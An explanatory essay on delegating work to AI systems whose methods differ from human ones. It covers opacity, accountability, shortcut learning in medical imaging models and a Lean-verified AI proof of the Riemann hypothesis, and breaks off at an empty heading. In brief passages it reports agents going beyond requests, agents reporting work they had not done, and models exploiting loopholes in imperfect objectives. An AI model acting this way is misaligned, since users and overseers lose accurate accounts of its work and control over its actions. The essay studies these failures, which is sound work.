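# Delegating human tasks to AI systems that solve them differently: understanding, checking and accountability

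## Basic ideas about handing tasks to machines

Delegation means giving a task to another person or a machine while keeping an interest in, and usually responsibility for, the result. People delegated tasks to machines long before AI. A pocket calculator, for example, follows a procedure that an engineer wrote down and others can look up. Most current AI systems instead learn their methods in training, and those methods are often unlike anything a person would do. A *mismatch* is the difference between how a machine solves a task and how a person would solve or explain it. It raises the question of whether whoever delegated the task can still understand the work, check it, and answer for it if it goes wrong.

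### Goals and methods

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) gives an early formal account of delegation. A client A delegates to a contractor B when A needs or wants something B can do and includes it in A's own plan. The task is written as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. Delegating an action always includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a goal always includes delegating at least one action, though the client may not know which.

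In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only executes it, as when the client asks for forty double-sided copies of a page. In open delegation, the client specifies little beyond the goal, such as making sure the shareholders know by Friday, and the contractor chooses the means. Most real requests fall somewhere between the two. Clients often lack the local or up-to-date knowledge needed to specify a task fully, which can be a good reason to delegate openly. However, Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that a more capable and independent contractor is more likely to choose a solution that differs from the one the client had in mind.

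An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal using tools such as files, programs and accounts. Requests to agents nearly always leave room for interpretation. If a user writes "Fix this piece of code", the agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide what to report afterwards. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, for instance by going beyond the request or reporting work it had not done. They found 4,367 such posts. This count is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because people post about what annoys them and the program that sorted the posts missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found. A follow-up study with 73 experienced users had a more worrying result: the failures they rated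 as most severe were also the ones they rated as hardest to notice. The users were rating described scenarios, and nobody measured whether they would notice the failures in practice. But if these ratings are right, users are least likely to catch the most severe failures.

### Where a trained model's method comes from

A programmer builds a tax calculator by writing out the tax rules, whereas a developer trains a neural network (a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections) by writing a procedure that learns from data. Each connection has a number, called its weight, which starts out more or less random. When the network produces an answer for an example, the training procedure measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of repetitions, the weights contain a method that no one chose but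 that works, at least on examples like those in the data. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training and leave the specific behaviours to emerge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies that its language models learn inscrutable even to the people who built them.

### Three kinds of opacity

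A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it reached its result. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity that people often conflate in public debate.

Burrell gives three causes for why a system may be hard to understand. The first is secrecy. A company may conceal how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to all. These two have fairly obvious remedies, such as letting an auditor in or hiring a programmer. The third is the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, which remains a problem even for an expert with full access to the system. "High dimensions" here means that each input consists of hundreds or thousands of separate numbers, which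 the method weighs together.

Burrell's first example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It receives each scan as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, so a scan of 20 by 20 pixels gives 400 values. Between the pixels and the answer is a middle layer of units. Each unit multiplies every pixel's value by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. A final layer turns those numbers into a score for each digit from 0 to 9. A person explaining how to tell an 8 from a 3 would mention loops, because the 8 has two closed ones and the 3 is open on the left. Burrell displayed the middle units' weights as small grey pictures, which show only smudges and no units that pick out closed loops or horizontal bars. The network still reads digits well, but a reader who inspects every number in it can't explain its answers in terms of loops.

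The spam filter is the more telling example because it is simpler. It records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in each email and ignores their order. Training gives each word a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new email and labels it spam if the total passes a threshold. Burrell tried this on an email of the "Nigerian" type, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help. A human reader recognises the story as a con, but the filter registers only which words are present. Some of its heavily weighted words fit a human idea of spam ("click", "guarantee"), but a word as bland as "our" also counts strongly. Anyone with patience could redo the sum by hand, and it would account for the verdict completely and exactly, but it would not be the kind of reason a person gives or wants. Burrell argues that the code and the data may each be readable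 while the interplay between them is not.

Both systems are tiny by current standards, and research has moved on since 2016. OpenAI has trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. In one of these models, the researchers isolated a small circuit that closes a quotation in computer code with the right mark. It stores whether a single or double mark opened the quotation, then copies that mark to the end. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. A human programmer would have written much the same method, so the mismatch between human and machine methods is not inevitable. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable. The conference paper *Weight-sparse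 transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

### A client and an accountant

Several words in this subject have different meanings, though they sound interchangeable. Suppose a shop owner gives an accountant a box of receipts and gets back a tax return.

*Verification* means establishing that the return is correct, whether or not anyone understands how the accountant reached it. The owner might add up the columns again or pay a second accountant to redo the work and compare the results. *Understanding* means being able to say why a result holds, what it depends on and when it would fail. An owner who understands the deduction for the van can say that it depends on business use and would shrink if the family took the van on holiday. An *explanation* is what the accountant says when the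 owner asks about a figure, and it is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the figure. An accountant who copied last year's number and then found a rule to justify it may give an explanation that is plausible, even legally sound, but unfaithful. *Human oversight* of AI means people monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping a system's work. The owner oversees the accountant in the same way by reading the draft and refusing to sign it.

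*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a result, answer for it and bear the consequences, for example when the tax authority writes with questions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, a system that publishes everything about itself is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it and nobody has to answer for it.

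The shop owner remains accountable for the tax return after handing over the receipts. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Choosing a Tax Return Preparer* warns American taxpayers that they are legally responsible for everything on their return, even when they followed a preparer's advice. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Boyle* (1985) suggests that they must check roughly as much as they are able to. Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to file the estate tax return and asked about it several times. The lawyer had left the deadline off his calendar and filed three months late, and the tax authority charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45. Boyle argued that he had relied on his lawyer, but the Court unanimously rejected this because it takes no training to find out a deadline and make sure someone meets it. The Court added that a client may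 reasonably rely on an accountant or lawyer for advice on the substance of tax law. Most taxpayers could not detect an error in that advice, and making them seek a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert.

Someone still has to do the checking that the client cannot do. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements: the client keeps the task of checking, gives it to a third party, leaves it to the contractor, or drops it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) objects to the third arrangement for AI, which is tempting because a system can run endless tests on its own output. The paper argues that self-checking misses the errors a model makes consistently, and that even perfect self-checking would not settle accountability. In high-stakes work, a person who understands the content must still accept responsibility for using it. How much that person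 must understand is less clear, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) asks for understanding appropriate to the responsibility, along with access to the evidence and the authority to decide. By that standard, the shop owner needs to know far less tax law than the accountant does.

### Why human specialists cause less trouble

People generally accept that a shop owner cannot follow an accountant's reasoning, so it may be unfair to demand more of AI. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes roughly this argument. Human decisions are opaque too, because people act on hunches and often give reasons afterwards that do not match what moved them. If we accept such reasons from people, the paper argues, we should accept the same kind from machines and not insist on seeing their inner workings.

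In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill grants that people are opaque but replies that they are all opaque in much the same way. He argues that human thought evolved slowly and varies little between people, whereas AI systems change fast and are built from very different data and goals. A prejudiced program may therefore discriminate in less familiar ways than a prejudiced loan officer, and its prejudice may be harder to detect. Hill asserts this human uniformity without measuring it, and some of the argument relies on speculative catastrophes. Still, the narrower point seems right. Clients know from a lifetime among people that people get tired, cut corners or pad the bill, but this experience doesn't help them guess which email will defeat a filter that adds up word weights.

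Lange (2025) adds in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that human experts share methods and standards, so a colleague can often reconstruct their reasoning. Experts also show signs of failure, such as hesitation or incoherence, that many AI systems lack. This is less true of recent language models, which write out reasoning and can express doubt, though that text may not match the process that produced the answer.

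Rules and social expectations also govern a human specialist's work. In the United States, a paid tax preparer must have an identification number and sign the return, and can face penalties for an unreasonable or reckless understatement of tax (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) notes that AI systems lack the reputations, role expectations and accountability structures that help people put a human colleague's errors in context. Such arrangements exist for people because human specialists do cause trouble. Economists call one form of this the principal–agent problem, in which the person doing the work has their own motives and may withhold information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, doubt that most present AI agents have hidden agendas of this kind. But a fine does not deter a program from a related fault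 they describe, in which it exploits loopholes in an imperfectly stated objective and scores well while defeating the objective's purpose.

So the accountant's advantage comes less from having a transparent mind than from having a familiar one and working in institutions designed around its known weaknesses. People could build some of those institutions for AI, for example by making a named company liable, but making AI familiar would be much harder.

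### A chain of four steps

The worry about delegating to AI runs as follows:

1. The machine's method differs from the one a person would use.
2. So the person loses understanding of the work.
3. So the person cannot check it well.
4. So no one can properly answer for the result.

Each step in this chain can fail. The first fails for the quotation-mark circuit, which uses a method a programmer would recognise. Where the method does differ, a person may still understand the result in another way, as the shop owner can understand the van deduction without knowing how the accountant arrived at it. Whether lost understanding leads to poor checking depends heavily on the task. Tomašev and colleagues note that a program can check a formal proof automatically, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Checking can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding,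 such as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Boyle's estate paid for a mistake that Boyle neither made nor knew about, so the law can hold someone liable without full understanding or control. Philosophers dispute whether this is fair when a machine makes the mistake. Some argue that no one can fairly bear responsibility for a harm if no one knew of or controlled what the machine did, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

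## A pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals

Pneumonia, a lung infection, often appears on a chest X-ray as a pale patch where the lung should look dark. By 2018, several research groups had trained neural networks to detect it, but usually tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals that had supplied the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined whether such a network would work as well at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data.

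### Three hospital systems

The researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana data was an outpatient. The labelling also differed, as Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

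The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They measured accuracy by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
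|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the pooled test. On X-rays from either hospital alone, it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's X-rays, give or take 0.02. Skill at reading lungs can't explain the 0.931, because the network scored lower on each hospital's X-rays separately. The higher pooled score must come from pairs in which one X-ray is from the NIH and the other from Mount Sinai.

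To gain from those pairs, the network would have to tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Zech and colleagues suspect that the other clues were subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

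### How recognising the hospital earns a good score

Suppose hospital A has 100 X-rays, 30 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 300, of which 3 show pneumonia. A detector ignores the lungs completely. It works out which hospital an X-ray came from and gives every image from A a score of 0.30 and every image from B a score of 0.01. There are 33 sick patients and 367 healthy ones, which makes 33 × 367 = 12,111 pairs:

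| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Higher score goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 30 × 297 = 8,910 | the sick patient |
| A | A | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | neither (tie) |
| B | B | 3 × 297 = 891 | neither (tie) |
| B | A | 3 × 70 = 210 | the healthy patient |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8,910 + 1,495.5) / 12,111, or about 0.86. Within either hospital, the detector's AUC is exactly 0.5, so it would not help a doctor at A decide which of 100 patients needs antibiotics.

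Zech and colleagues ran this check on their real data. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than either network trained at a single hospital achieved on that hospital's own X-rays.

The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether the pneumonia network was using the hospital to make its predictions. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When they made the hospital more informative, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. I find this hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital.

 

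Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the results there are uncertain, and the true value behind the 0.815 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the best Indiana score of the three, so pooling the data had not badly harmed its performance. But anyone who relied on the 0.931 would have greatly overestimated how well it worked there.

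Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as a model's use of features that predict the answer in its training data but have no causal connection to the task.

### The asthma rule

A mid-1990s project had already met a related problem while trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But another program in the project, which generated readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

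The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. But the pattern was dangerous as a rule for deciding whom to admit, because it would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they could not tell what else needed correcting, so they rejected the networks and used logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

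Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that is both accurate and readable. It computes a patient's risk as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw one that makes no medical sense. The asthma pattern was there again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-writing program hadn't produced a rule about it.

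### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both studies are old, and medical models have changed a lot since. The closest recent parallel comes from pathology, where developers now build on foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of microscope images of tissue. In June 2026, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and its partners reported tests of 20 such models. They could use the models' internal features to identify the hospital that had prepared a slide, with 88–98% accuracy. This would be harmless if the information didn't affect later diagnoses, but in one case a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), likewise traced errors in classifying cancers to similar-looking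 images from the same medical centre.

Developers can reduce the problem. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models further training. This raised the models' average score on BIFOLD's robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures how much more strongly a model's features reflect biology than the hospital. Before this training, one model's features sorted lymph-node images into groups that matched the medical centre and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched whether the tissue contained cancer and had no relation to the centre, even though none of the five centres had contributed to the training. Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, also found encouraging robustness in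 some recent models, especially when their training included a few slides with varied staining.

Models can also learn shortcuts unrelated to the hospital. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict a tumour's molecular features from its appearance. These features often occur together, so a model can predict one mutation by detecting signs of another. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions based only on the tumour grade that pathologists already record.

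The recent evidence on chest X-rays is more mixed. An older network detected collapsed lungs much better when the X-ray showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition (an AUC of 0.940, against 0.770 without one). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in a newer model, 0.840 against 0.812. It also found other signs of shortcuts inside the model, but some of the study's drain labels were wrong, so this is weak evidence either way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and found that one of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", such as pacemaker leads.

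General-purpose models can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is mainly a fault in the test, since a model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is available. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. It got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, where guessing would give 20%. The images therefore helped a lot, but the 66% score overstates how much they contributed.

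### Why the tests missed it

Developers normally set aside part of their data to test whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. But if the test X-rays come from the same hospitals, they contain the same shortcut, and a model that uses it scores higher. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) makes this point about the asthma pattern, since a model that learns the pattern scores higher on the test data.

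Testing at an unfamiliar hospital exposes shortcuts that differ between hospitals, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest drains. Patients with a collapsed lung get drains in every hospital, so a network that detects drains instead of the collapsed lung could pass tests at any of them. It would then fail on the patients it is meant to help, those in the emergency department whose collapsed lung no one has found or treated yet.

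A human expert reviewing the network's work would probably look for mistakes in the wrong place. Radiologists know which X-rays are hard for radiologists, such as those with a faint patch or one hidden behind the heart. They have no reason to expect errors to depend on who made the scanner. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, but Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Inpatients also had more pneumonia (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within a single hospital. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes Alzheimer's classifiers that used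 cues people cannot see at all, in this case signs of a patient's sex and race in brain scans.

Better tests include comparing a model with a ranking by hospital alone, or scoring patients with and without drains separately. However, someone first has to think of the hospital or the drain. Not understanding the model's method weakens checking in this case because people can test for any shortcut they suspect, but have little basis for deciding what to suspect.

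### Readable models or proven reliability

Because of problems like these, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use models people can understand from the start. In her view, trying to explain an opaque model afterwards perpetuates bad practice. The asthma case supports her argument well. Reading the model revealed the danger before any patient was harmed, and the readable model of 2015 was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods tested on the same data (AUC 0.858, against 0.846 and 0.849).

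The X-ray case is harder for Rudin's position than the asthma case, because asthma is a named entry in a patient's record, whereas an X-ray consists of pixels that mean nothing individually (Burrell's third kind of opacity). Rudin and colleagues have built image models that support each classification by showing which parts of the picture resemble stored examples. Such a model might well expose the metal token, since a doctor would see a picture of a token offered as evidence of pneumonia. It would help less with traces of image compression, because the stored example could look like ordinary lung. Zech and colleagues did find the token with an after-the-fact method, using heat maps that highlight the regions that most influenced a network, though they call such methods inexact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more generally that approximate explanations can still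 help clinicians understand a system and make better decisions with it.

The philosopher Alex London thinks that demanding explanations gets medicine's priorities wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and plausible theories have sometimes led them to harm patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London thinks that careful testing of whether a treatment or a program works is what justifies using it, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths.

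London can fairly reply that the 0.931 in the X-ray case never demonstrated reliability. A test in Indiana exposed the problem, and running it didn't require understanding the network. But the comparison with aspirin is limited because, while aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, a network's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting sicker patients. Its reliability has to be shown again after each such change, and a test with as few cases as Indiana had will give an imprecise answer.

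Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view but say more about what counts as evidence. They argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if there are good indications that it is reliable, including validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The pneumonia network would have done well on validation, if that meant the usual test on held-out X-rays, but badly on robustness. Their standard would therefore correctly count against trusting it, provided that nobody treated validation as a substitute for robustness tests. They also hold that a doctor needs more than a reliable result to decide what to do.

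The asthma model was reliable in the sense that its predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care. In a 2022 talk, Caruana called it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen, but said it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Reading the model was cheaper than running a clinical trial of the admission decisions, and safer, because a trial might have revealed the problem only after some asthma patients had been sent home.

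The two sides therefore disagree most where a model can't be made readable without losing accuracy and no one can list in advance the conditions that might make it fail. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This would rule out letting the pneumonia detector clear patients by itself, but might allow its use as a second reader beside a radiologist. The radiologist would still have to read each X-ray independently, and keep the skill to do so. The hospital could test the detector on its own recent X-rays, separately for each department and scanner, and repeat the test whenever the equipment changed.

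## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is checked but not understood

A hospital that tests a pneumonia detector can only look for faults that someone has thought of. Mathematicians have a stronger check. If someone writes out a proof in enough detail, a program can check every step, so nobody has to guess beforehand where a mistake might be. In November 2026, such a check made mathematicians confident in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them fully understood, including the one who released it.

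On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note rather than a paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The zeta function, ζ(s), takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that ζ(s) equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the "trivial" zeros) and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2.

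Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it limits as tightly as possible how much the number of primes below any given point can differ from the expected number. Alpöge's code also proves the same kind of statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function.

### The missing paper

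Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, partly in an area of number theory where he has "little mastery". He had a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought it would be wrong to publish such a text, so he posted only the Lean code.

The figure of 250,000 pages describes one unedited machine-written document, and the argument needs far fewer. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or about 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) scaled the page count down in proportion to the line count and estimated fewer than 1,300 pages. This estimate is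 rough because Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible, so each of its lines may take more prose to explain than a line of the original.

Before the rewrite, volunteers had tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. According to Jay, they could remove only about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. So the original contained little unused code, but the same results could be proved in much shorter ways.

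No complete proof in ordinary mathematical prose had appeared by 26 November. The closest was a 265-page guide by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as a work in progress.

### How a program checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that computers do it instead.

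In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the code applies this function to anything other than a proof of A, the types do not match and Lean reports an error. Longer arguments consist of many such steps, which lead back to definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms.

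A fairly small program called the kernel checks that the types match throughout the finished object. A wrong step will fail this check whether a brilliant mathematician, a careless one or a language model wrote the code.

An author can still skip a step in Lean by filling the gap with the placeholder "sorry" or by adding new axioms. A standard command exposes both by listing everything a theorem assumes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran it on the Riemann code and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These allow one to treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as a single object.

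### Four questions about the code

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to judge a theorem that comes with AI-generated Lean code in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof passed all four checks. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and human experts review what goes into it.

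On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But this statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, even though it is not the intended theorem.

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader has to know that n starts at 0 here, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. They also have to know why s = 1 is excluded. The zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must return a value for every input. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition independently of Alpöge's proof.

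Other theorems are much harder to read in this way. The startup Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

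**Compilation** is done by machines, but it takes a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on an earlier project, the 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Riemann code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, according to Jay, and within a day dozens of people had reported success.

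A theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" may not state the Riemann hypothesis if its author has redefined a term it uses. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

**The validity of the proof.** The kernel, the program that checks proofs in Lean, can have bugs, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture says that, starting from any positive whole number, one always reaches 1 by repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted because the kernel was missing a check. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. But the main independent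 checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses this case to question the idea of a second checker. He knows of no second checker that has caught an error the kernel missed. De Moura replies that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, and that a newer version of nanoda had already fixed the one in nanoda. Paulson's point is a good reason not to rely on a single backup, but it applies less to the Riemann checks, which used several checkers written in different programming languages.

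One of these was con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. If standard set theory is consistent, con-leche's method cannot accept a proof of a false statement. The consistency proof does not cover bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so the developers also translated it into a second programming language, Rust.

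Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. So an AI-written program helped to check an AI-written proof, and people trust the program partly because the official kernel accepted its consistency proof. This is a little circular, but nanoda, a separate kernel by another programmer, also accepted the Riemann proof. A hidden exploit would also have had to survive Sernau's rewrite, which Rubinstein tested with six kernels. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

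People still had to decide which axioms and checkers to trust, but the only mathematics they had to read was the theorem's statement. Pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the entire claimed result. Few delegated tasks require so little reading, since most have no exact specification to compare the result with and take far more effort to check.

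### How AI proofs differ from human ones

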